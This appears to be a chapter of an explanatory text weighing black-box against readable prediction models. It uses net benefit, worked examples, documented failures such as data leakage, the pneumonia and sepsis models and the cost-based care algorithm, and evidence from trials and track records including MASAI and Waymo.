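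A model's written reasoning can still be useful to someone who needs a good argument rather than the model's actual reasons. If the model writes that a blood test rules out a disease, a doctor can check both the test result and the medical claim. But a bank that refuses a loan must give the applicant the actual reasons, so it would have to test the model's stated reasons on altered cases, as it would with a post hoc explanation.

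## What an accuracy gap is worth

AsymMirai, the partly readable mammogram model, puts about 50 more of every 1,000 random pairs of patients in the wrong order than Mirai does. But a hospital decides individually whether to call each woman back for another scan, so it needs to know how many of those decisions would change and how much good or harm the changes would do.

### Why a higher AUC may change nothing

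Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is 10% or more. The 1,000 patients form 90,000 pairs of one ill and one healthy person. A readable model puts 20 ill and 600 healthy patients below 10% and ranks only half of the 12,000 pairs among them correctly. A black box puts the same people below 10% but ranks 80% of those pairs correctly, and the two models give everyone else the same predictions. The black box therefore ranks 3,600 more pairs correctly, which raises the AUC by 0.04, but doctors will treat exactly the same patients with either model.

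A model with a higher AUC can also give less accurate probabilities. Nam and colleagues compared two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. According to *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit*, the model with the higher AUC (0.67 versus 0.61) was somewhat miscalibrated. A urologist can't tell from those facts which model would lead to better decisions.

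The error rate is no better, because it treats a missed cancer and a needless biopsy as equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy, which is one minus the error rate, was still the most common measure at two of them, and AUC was the most common at the third, a health conference.

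### Deriving net benefit

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a measure that depends only on the decisions a model leads to and on how much each kind of mistake matters. *Decision curve analysis revisited* explains where its weights come from:

1. Treating a person who has the disease brings a benefit B. Treating a person who doesn't have it does a harm H.
2. If a patient's risk is p, treatment does more good than harm on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H.
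3. Let t be the risk at which a doctor would be undecided. The two sides are equal there, so H/B = t/(1 − t).
4. Add up the benefits and harms for everyone the model selects for treatment. Dividing by B and by the number of people gives

net benefit = true positives per person − false positives per person × t/(1 − t).

With t at 10%, the weight is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, so nine needless treatments cancel out one useful one.

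Doctors can find t by asking how many people they would treat to help one. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives the example of a urologist who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer, so t is 10%. The urologist thinks nobody with a risk below 5% should have a biopsy, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and doubts that many patients with a risk above 20% would refuse one. Van Calster and colleagues report a wider range for a model of ovarian tumors, for which doctors from several countries gave thresholds between 5% and 40%.

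Sometimes the effects of a treatment determine t. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of people. For someone with a 10% risk, the drug prevents as much harm as it causes, so t is 10%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, t would be 5%.

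### A screening program for 10,000 people

Suppose a hospital screens the same 10,000 patients with each of two models and treats those with a predicted risk of at least 10%. The numbers are invented.

| | Simple model | Complex model |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients treated (true positives) | 350 | 365 |
| Healthy patients treated (false positives) | 1,150 | 1,085 |
| True positives per person | 0.0350 | 0.0365 |
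| False positives per person × 1/9 | 0.0128 | 0.0121 |
| Net benefit | 0.0222 | 0.0244 |

The complex model's lead of 0.0022 is equivalent to about 22 more true positives per 10,000 patients, with no additional false positives. It finds 15 more ill patients and avoids 65 needless treatments. Nine avoided treatments count as one true positive, so the 65 add about 7.

The hospital should also compare both models with treating nobody and treating everyone. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. If 500 of the 10,000 are ill, treating everyone has a net benefit of −0.056, so either model is much better than both policies. But Nam's group found that one biopsy model did worse than giving a biopsy to every man with a raised blood marker, because the model underestimated the risk of cancer.

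The figure of 22 is uncertain even with 10,000 patients, because only a few hundred are ill. Suppose the complex model caught 60 ill patients that the simple one missed, and the simple one caught 45 that the complex one missed. Suppose also that 335 healthy patients were treated only under the complex model and 400 only under the simple one. The 95% interval for the gain would then run from about 1 to 43.

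Vickers and colleagues argue that statistical significance shouldn't decide the choice between two models. Someone rushing home, for example, should take a bus that averages 30 minutes over one that averages 35, even if the difference isn't significant. This is right when the options are otherwise equal, but a hospital that would give up a readable model for a gain in accuracy has more reason to test the models on more patients first.

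### When the ranking changes

If the hospital kept the same 10,000 decisions and only weighed the mistakes differently, the complex model would do better at every t, because it treats more ill patients and fewer healthy ones. Its lead would be worth 18 true positives at a t of 5% and 31 at 20%. But a hospital with a different t also treats different people, so it has to count true and false positives again. The next table adds invented counts for two other thresholds.

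| Treat at a risk of | Simple: ill / healthy treated | Complex: ill / healthy treated | Simple: net benefit | Complex: net benefit | Complex model's gain, in true positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 420 / 2,400 | 430 / 2,350 | 0.0294 | 0.0306 | +13 |
| 10% | 350 / 1,150 | 365 / 1,085 | 0.0222 | 0.0244 | +22 |
| 20% | 230 / 440 | 250 / 560 | 0.0120 | 0.0110 | −10 |

At a treatment threshold of 20%, doctors using the complex model treat 140 more people than doctors using the simple one, but only 20 more of the people they treat are ill. That is 14% of the additional patients, less than the 20% that would justify treatment. The complex model probably overestimates risk in this range. The hospital may be able to fix this by recalibrating the model, which means adjusting its forecasts to match observed frequencies.

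A decision curve plots net benefit against t. Here the two models' curves cross somewhere between 10% and 20%, so the better model depends on how the hospital weighs a missed illness against a needless treatment.

For a test that gives only a yes or no, simple arithmetic gives the crossing point. In the urologist's example, giving all 100 men a biopsy finds 25 high-grade cancers and leads to 75 needless biopsies. Using a new marker to choose whom to biopsy finds 22 cancers and leads to 50 needless biopsies, so it misses 3 cancers but avoids 25 needless biopsies. The two options are equally good when t/(1 − t) is 3/25, or t is about 11%. Giving every man a biopsy is better below that threshold, and using the marker is better above it.

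Net benefit assumes that treating one patient doesn't stop another from getting treatment. If a clinic has exactly 1,000 appointments, t no longer determines who gets one. For that case, Flores and colleagues recommend measures that count how many of the people selected have the disease. The clinic can compare models by counting the ill patients among each model's top 1,000.

### Money, years of life and extra tests

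A bank can work out t from its accounts. Suppose a default costs it $6,000 and a repaid loan earns it $1,000. It should refuse an applicant when p × 6,000 is greater than (1 − p) × 1,000, which happens when the risk p is above 1/7, or about 14%. If a complex model caught 15 more defaults per 10,000 applicants and wrongly refused 65 fewer good borrowers, it would be worth $155,000 to the bank (15 × $6,000 + 65 × $1,000). The good borrowers would gain too, but that gain doesn't appear in the bank's accounts.

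*A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* (Rapsomaniki, White and colleagues, 2011) expresses net benefit in years of life, so that a hospital can compare a better model with other ways to spend its money. If each true positive in the screening example added two years of life, the complex model's lead would be worth about 44 years of life per 10,000 patients, which patients would lose if the model were rejected without a good reason.

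The gain can also disappear if the complex model needs an extra test. To account for the test's burden, Vickers and colleagues ask how many tests doctors would do to find one case if the test were perfect. If the answer is 30 MRI scans, each scan counts as a loss of 1/30, or 0.033, in net benefit. That is 15 times the complex model's lead of 0.0022. The lead would offset only a test so minor that doctors would give it to 450 people to find one case.

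### What opacity costs

One drawback of a model with many inputs is that data-entry errors are more likely. In the earlier COMPAS example, Rudin assumed a 1% error rate on each of 130 inputs, which would put at least one mistake on about 73% of forms. At the same rate, a score with five inputs would have mistakes on only about 5% of forms. Rudin reports that typing errors seem common in COMPAS and have sometimes determined whether people got bail.

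The result also depends on the errors being independent. If a tenth of the staff get 10% of entries wrong and everyone else makes no mistakes, the average is still 1%, but only about 10% of forms contain a mistake. Many mistakes leave the decision unchanged. In the screening example, errors would eliminate the complex model's lead if they made it miss about 6% of the ill patients it would otherwise find (22 of 365). A hospital can measure the effect of entry errors by re-entering a sample of forms and running the model on both versions.

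Typing errors come from having many inputs to enter by hand. A readable additive model with 130 inputs would have the same problem, while a black box that takes its data straight from electronic records would not.

Another problem arises when decision-makers have information that the model doesn't use. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to consider separately. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know about the omission. A judge who thinks the score already reflects seriousness will adjust too little. The opposite mistake is to count a fact twice. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk at 20%, partly because of low oxygen. A doctor who thinks the model didn't use oxygen might double the odds, which raises the estimate to 33%.

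Researchers have measured this loss of accuracy, though not in courts or hospitals. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm, and sometimes had useful information that it lacked. They tended to give the algorithm's prediction the same weight whether or not they had such information, which raised their error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which inputs the algorithm used cut their error by 25%, even when they weren't shown its formula.

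So a seller can remove part of this problem by publishing the list of inputs. A readable formula would also show each input's weight, but it has no weight for a fact it leaves out, so the judge would have to decide how much that fact matters whether or not the formula is readable.

Experts also have trouble combining their knowledge with a model's. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a study by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and ignored how much those predictions overlapped with what they already knew. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case either to the AI or to a person working without it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that an AI's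 help depends on what it adds to what a person already knows.

Showing people the formula doesn't reliably solve the problem. In the apartment-pricing experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw the formula were better at correcting the model's large mistakes when they made their own estimate before seeing the model. In a forecasting experiment reported in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), people who saw the model's workings changed its forecasts less often. But when people who could also adjust the model's parts did change a forecast, they tended to make the largest changes and the largest errors.

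The third disadvantage of a black box, and possibly the largest, is that its faults are harder to find. It is also the hardest disadvantage to quantify. The evidence consists of individual cases, such as the asthma term in the pneumonia model and the faulty cable records in New York. These cases show that reading a model can expose a fault, but not how often people miss a fault in a black box that they would have found in a readable model.

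### What simplicity costs

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that under certain conditions simplifying a rule makes it both less accurate and less fair than it could be. People often expect a simple rule to be fairer instead, because everyone can see how it works.

In their setup, a college or lender admits the applicants with the highest scores. A simple rule ignores some facts about applicants, so it groups together people who differ and gives them all the group's average score. They measure efficiency, which is the average quality of those admitted, and equity, which is the share of those admitted who come from a disadvantaged group.

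Their example is a college that stops reading essays. To use invented numbers, suppose 200 applicants with the same grades are competing for 30 places, and half of them are from a disadvantaged group. Sixty advantaged applicants and 30 disadvantaged ones have strong essays. Those with strong essays would score 90 at college, and the rest would score 50.

| Rule | Average quality of those admitted | Share from the disadvantaged group |
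|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays and choose at random | 68 | 50% |
| Choose at random among strong essays | 90 | 33% |
| Admit disadvantaged applicants with strong essays first | 90 | 100% |

The last rule beats the simple one on both measures. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every simple rule of this kind, some other rule does at least as well on both measures no matter how many people the college admits, and does better on both for at least one number of places.

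They also prove that simplifying creates a reason to discriminate. When the college reads essays, knowing an applicant's group adds no information about quality. Once it stops reading them, advantaged applicants average 74 and disadvantaged ones 62, so a college that cares only about quality would start to prefer the advantaged group. Agan and Starr found a similar effect in hiring, where racial gaps in callbacks grew after some places barred employers from asking about criminal records.

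The proofs rest on several assumptions, including that an applicant's group doesn't affect true quality once all the other facts are known. The disadvantaged group's share of applicants must also shrink with every step up in quality, so a lower average quality isn't enough. The results cover decision trees and rules that drop inputs, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether they extend to linear formulas, so they don't clearly apply to a GAM either.

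The table also shows that a more complete model isn't automatically fairer than a simple one, since reading everyone's essays raised quality but lowered the disadvantaged group's share from 50% to 33%. The rule that improved both measures is easy to read, but it used group membership, which the law may forbid. The theorem shows that a better and more detailed rule exists, but that rule doesn't have to be a black box, and it may not be the one a seller is offering. Rudin responds to the general worry by arguing that people can find and debate unfairness more easily in a readable model, although that doesn't restore the information the model has dropped.

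In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) trained boosted trees on the credit records of more than 200,000 borrowers, using over 500 inputs. A lender free to use this model as it liked would approve non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority ones. Restricting the lender to a simple linear model cut this gap by only 1.0 point and made predictions considerably worse. Letting the lender use the complex model, but auditing it for the inputs most closely related to group differences, brought the gap close to zero, and the model still predicted well.

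This is good evidence that an audit can do more for fairness than requiring a simple model. It is weaker evidence against readable models in general, because the simple model was a linear regression on a few variables. On the home-equity loans, a linear model also did worse than the best black boxes, but a readable EBM nearly matched them. Blattner and colleagues also find that requiring simple models can still be the better policy when the lender's aims differ greatly from the regulator's, when an audit can't easily detect the difference, or when simple models are almost as accurate as complex ones.

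### When the gap justifies a black box

A hospital or bank can put these costs and benefits into one comparison. It should choose the black box if

gain in net benefit × people assessed × value of one true positive > added cost of opacity.

Suppose the hospital in the screening example assesses 10,000 patients a year and values each true positive at $20,000. The complex model's gain is then worth $444,000 a year. Outside testing and monitoring cost $150,000, and entering the extra inputs costs $10 per patient, or $100,000. The hospital also estimates a 10% yearly chance of a fault that a readable model would have exposed, and thinks such a fault would do as much harm as losing 100 true positives, which adds an expected $200,000. These costs total $450,000, so the hospital should narrowly prefer the simple model.

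If it assessed 20,000 patients, the gain would double to $889,000. The cost of testing would stay the same, so even if the other costs doubled, the total cost would be $750,000 and the black box would be the better choice. With the original number of patients, the black box would also be the better choice if the chance of a hidden fault were 5%. The answer therefore depends heavily on that chance, which is the figure with the least evidence, and a hospital that can't defend its estimate should repeat the calculation with several.

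The gain in accuracy should also outweigh the drawbacks of opacity at every threshold that reasonable doctors would use. In the screening example it doesn't at 20%, where the simple model makes better decisions even if opacity is ignored. Vickers and colleagues would call the benefit of such a complex model unproven, or limited to people with particular preferences. If some of the hospital's doctors would use a 20% threshold, the hospital should keep the simple model until it has recalibrated the complex one and compared the two again.

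## Testing a model whose workings are unknown

The hospital in the last example had to guess how likely the black box was to have a serious hidden fault before it could choose between its models. It can replace part of that guess with tests if it knows which faults to test for. A good score on held-out records isn't enough, because every faulty model described below did well on a test of that kind before anyone found the fault.

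### Leaked answers

Leakage means that a model has information during training or testing that it won't have in real use, so its score is too high. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered reviews from 17 fields that had found leakage in a total of 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These papers are not a random sample, so the list can't show how common leakage is in general, but it includes 48 of the 71 clinical studies in Christodoulou's review.

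Leaks take several forms. Sometimes the same patient appears in both the training and the test records. An input can also reveal the answer, as when a study predicted high blood pressure from inputs that included drugs for treating it. Other tests leave out the hard cases, as one study of autism did by excluding borderline cases.

Kapoor and Narayanan then checked 12 papers on predicting civil war that had published their data and code. Four claimed that complex models beat logistic regression, and only those four had leakage. After correction, the complex models were no better in three of the four papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

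Some of these leaks came from filling in missing values. Suppose a bank replaces missing incomes with the average for borrowers with the same outcome, which is $60,000 for those who repaid and $40,000 for those who defaulted. Boosted trees can learn that an income of exactly $40,000 means default. Logistic regression gains less from the leak because it has a single weight for income and can't treat exactly $40,000 differently from nearby incomes. In the civil war data, leakage affected both simple and complex models, but the complex ones picked up false patterns more easily. A surprisingly large accuracy gap between a complex model and a simple one is therefore a reason to check for leakage before choosing the complex model.

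Finding these errors required the code as well as the papers, and the buyer of a secret model doesn't have the code. But the buyer can record the model's predictions for new cases and compare them with the outcomes later. Because the outcomes hadn't happened when the model made its predictions, they can't have leaked into them.

### Shortcuts in X-rays

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the outcome in the available data without being a sign of the disease. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

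The model got its high score largely by recognizing the hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without examining the lungs, would have given an AUC of 0.861. A network the researchers trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two places.

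On Mount Sinai's X-rays alone, the pneumonia network's AUC was 0.805, and on the NIH's alone it was 0.733. So the network was no worse at finding pneumonia in Indiana than at either of those sites, and the AUC of 0.931 had overstated its ability from the start. The result there is imprecise, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

An experiment confirmed the explanation. When pneumonia was equally common at both training hospitals, the network's AUC was 0.739 on X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the researchers chose patients so that 9.9% had pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the shortcut raised the AUC at the training hospitals to 0.899 but lowered it in Indiana to 0.641.

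Rudin writes that the network in this case picked up on the word "portable", which goes further than the evidence. Zech and colleagues found text about portable scanners on emergency-department X-rays and warned that a network could learn to treat portable scans as a sign of pneumonia, but they didn't show that theirs had.

### Asthma and intensive care

The neural network that ranked asthmatics as less likely to die of pneumonia came from a 1990s project. Its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, so anyone choosing by AUC would have picked it. The researchers discovered the asthma pattern only because another program, trained on the same records, produced rules that people could read. In 2015, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with some two-input terms to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The asthma pattern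 was visible in this model, which also had an AUC of about 0.86, so by then using a readable model no longer meant giving up accuracy on this task.

Testing the old network at more hospitals would probably not have exposed the fault, because other hospitals also treat asthmatics with pneumonia urgently. Zech and colleagues describe a similar danger with collapsed lungs. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show the chest tube that doctors insert to treat them. A network that had learned to recognize tubes could score well at every hospital and still miss patients who had not yet been treated.

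Another kind of test can find the asthma pattern in a black box. The hospital changes "no asthma" to "asthma" on a few hundred records, leaves everything else unchanged and checks whether the predicted risk falls. It can do the same for each input in turn and show the results to doctors. When inputs affect the prediction separately, this reveals almost as much as reading the model would. It can miss effects that appear only when two inputs change together, as in the refused loan example.

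### The wrong target

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial model that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The model predicted patients' future medical costs as a stand-in for how much care they would need. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown no problem.

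But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones. As a result, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that automatically qualified people for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Removing this difference would have raised the percentage of qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

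The researchers found the fault by comparing the scores with a second measure of need, the number of chronic conditions. A hospital can make the same comparison for any black-box model if it has the scores and its own records, but it first has to ask whether the outcome in the training data is the one it cares about.

### A sepsis model at other hospitals

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic kept the model's workings secret, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. According to the summary in *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive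 Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model flagged 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83 across several outside tests.

Part of the disagreement was about what counted as sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes rather than by the definition that matters to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that depends on the order may come too late to help.

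This first version was a logistic regression, a simple kind of model, but its details were secret. In 2022 Epic released a second version made of boosted trees, which hospitals can tune using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one 0.65 to 0.84. The more complex model performed better at all four health systems, although Epic had also corrected faults in the old version and all four systems had tuned the new one locally.

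| Health system | AUC of new version | Score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Flagged patients who develop sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The third column matters most to a hospital installing the model. If Michigan had copied Emory's cutoff of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Michigan's results also exclude the 30% of its sepsis patients who met the criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available. Each hospital therefore needs to test the model on its own patients, even after four good results elsewhere. In August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the first version.

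### What reading the formula would have shown

Interpretability would have helped with some of these faults and not others.

| Fault | Would a readable formula expose it? | A test that would |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs that give away the diagnosis | Yes, and so would a list of inputs | Record predictions before doctors act |
| Missing values filled in with help from the test outcomes | No | Wait for new cases |
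| Recognizing the hospital from an X-ray | Probably not | Calculate the AUC for each site separately |
| Asthma lowering the predicted risk | Yes | Change the asthma entry and rerun the model |
| Costs standing in for illness | No, but the documentation might | Compare scores with another measure of health |
| Different results at different hospitals | No | Test on local patients |

A formula shows how a model uses its inputs, but not how researchers split the data, what the outcome column measured or how patients elsewhere differ. The X-ray model's shortcut of recognizing the hospital would be hard to see even in a partly readable image network. On a typical NIH X-ray, about 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so the clues weren't confined to one patch that a radiologist could flag.

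Every fault in the table can be found with a test that doesn't require the model's formula. But as the asthma case shows, someone has to think of the right test or check every input. The table also includes only faults that somebody found, so we can't tell from it how many remain undiscovered in models now in use.

### Trials that measure outcomes

A model with none of these faults may still not help anyone. London's comparison of black boxes to drugs assumes that the models are tested in trials, and breast screening now has a large one. In Sweden's standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each woman's images from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those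 scored 10. The program also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit is just below the 20% increase that the researchers had set in advance as the margin, so AI support passed as no worse than double reading. The interval also includes 1, so the result doesn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

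Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women at screening, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. False alarms were equally common. Sensitivity, the share of the women's cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it.

Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have been diagnosed in the next two years otherwise. Finding them early may save lives later, or some may never have caused harm. The European panel takes the first view because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But harmless cancers also tend to be small, and settling the question will take longer follow-up.

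MASAI is still strong evidence that people can use a black box safely without understanding it. But at least one radiologist looked at every image, so the trial doesn't support letting the program read alone.

The CLOT trial (Walker and colleagues, 2023) tested an accurate model (AUC about 0.80) that predicts which children in hospital will develop blood clots. The trial covered 17,427 hospital stays. In one of the two groups, specialists reviewed the high-risk children and recommended preventive drugs for some. The children's own doctors accepted only 74 of 287 recommendations, and clots were about as common in both groups. The model was a regression, not a black box, so a readable model doesn't guarantee that doctors will act on its predictions.

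A weak model can help if people act on it. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned emergency patients in Cleveland to care with or without visible alerts from Epic's first sepsis model. The alerts also went to pharmacists. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. A hospital that looked only at AUC would have expected the opposite results from these two trials.

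### The rule of three

Most buyers have no trial to rely on, only a record of cases in which nothing has gone wrong yet. The rule of three turns such a record into a limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean record satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

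because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 cases without a failure, a hospital can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%. If it has seen one failure, the limit is about 4.7/n, and after two it is about 6.3/n.

In a Utah pilot, an AI from Nolla Health has been issuing first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit since October 5, 2026. It can choose among eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews them afterwards, every week. From then on, physicians check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

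| Patients reviewed, no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as | Failures per 100,000 patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

With a 10% sample, going from 500 reviews to 3,000 would take another 25,000 patients. Reviewers may also miss failures, since they may have only the same photos and answers as the AI. If they notice half of the failures, the limits double to 6% and 1.2%.

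A flawless record is unlikely. Nolla's system agreed with doctors in more than 96% of its internal test cases, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. At that rate, reviewers might disagree with three or four of the first 100 prescriptions. Most disagreements would be harmless, and the state needs to count the harmful ones separately. This is easier because the pilot requires Nolla to report adverse events within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

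A limit of 0.6% may be good enough for acne cream, whose likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but not for a drug that can kill. A regulator can choose the highest rate of serious harm it would tolerate, r, and require about 3/r cases without a serious harm before loosening the checks. If it would tolerate one serious harm in 10,000 patients, it would need about 30,000 such cases. At that rate, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no serious harm in the first 500 patients.

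### 270 million miles

Waymo's driverless cars have one of the longest records of any black box. Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles through June 2026, Fortune reported in November 2026. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference. If, for example, human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had 180, random variation would typically change the 180 by about 13, so the true reduction would almost certainly be between 79% and 85%.

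The record is much weaker evidence about deaths, because they are rarer. Kalra and Paddock calculated in RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the rate for US drivers, which was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This is the rule of three again. Waymo's 270 million miles would fall just short even if nobody had died in a crash with one of its cars.

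An average can also hide a situation that the cars handle badly. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways only in November 2025, paused the service in May 2026 after some cars drove into construction zones, and resumed it in July. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles over the problem during the pause.

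The fix didn't work well enough. On November 5, three cars entered a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On November 11, California barred the driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in every market.

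The mileage record didn't reveal this for two reasons. First, miles driven on city streets provide almost no evidence about how the cars handle freeway construction zones. If a fleet had met only 60 such closures and handled them all correctly, its failure rate there could still be 5%, however many millions of miles it had driven elsewhere. Second, nobody was hurt in the construction zones, so those trips count as successes when only injury crashes are recorded. A better record would also count near misses and report each type of road separately.

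The evidence about city streets, where Waymo's cars kept running, remains valid despite the ban. Limiting the cars to roads where they have done well follows the same principle as London's proposal to limit each medical system to the task on which it has proved accurate. Before it lifts the ban, the state wants evidence that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, and more miles of ordinary driving would not provide that evidence.

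### Updates and changed conditions

A model's track record applies to the version that was tested. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian screening data, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. For interval cancers, the two versions were almost equal, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The update looks like an improvement, but it changes which women's images get a second reader, and the trial did not test that change.

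The conditions in which a model is used can change even if the model doesn't. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared alerts from Epic's model in the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 cases. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, so staff had to relearn how seriously to take an alert.

When people act on a model's predictions, they can also change the outcomes used to test it. If a sepsis alert leads to early treatment and the patient never develops sepsis, the records will show a false alarm. Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, which an alert can prompt them to do. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version was introduced, so this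 effect was probably small in their study.

A hospital can sometimes avoid repeating a full review after a model is updated. Suppose doctors have reviewed 3,000 of the old version's outputs and found no failures. If the hospital runs the new version on the same cases and only 40 outputs differ, doctors need to review only those 40. If all 40 are acceptable, the hospital can count 3,000 cases without a failure for the new version too, provided that the seller didn't train it on those cases and that new patients resemble the old ones. The method suits programs that read stored forms or images. It works less well for a driverless car, because braking earlier changes what other road users do next.

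## Judging a single output

A hospital can test a black-box model thoroughly and still not know what to do with its next output. At Emory, with a cutoff that catches 60% of sepsis cases, about a quarter of the patients Epic's newer model flags develop sepsis. The doctor has to decide whether a particular flagged patient is one of them. Sellers usually offer her an explanation of the alert, and some models also output a confidence estimate.

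### How LIME, SHAP and saliency maps work

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a small readable model to the black box's behavior around one case. For a refused loan applicant, it works roughly like this:

1. LIME makes thousands of copies of her record, each with some of the facts changed.
2. It runs the black box on every copy and notes the predicted risk.
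3. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like her real record.
4. It fits a weighted sum of a few facts to these risks. The facts with the largest weights are the explanation.

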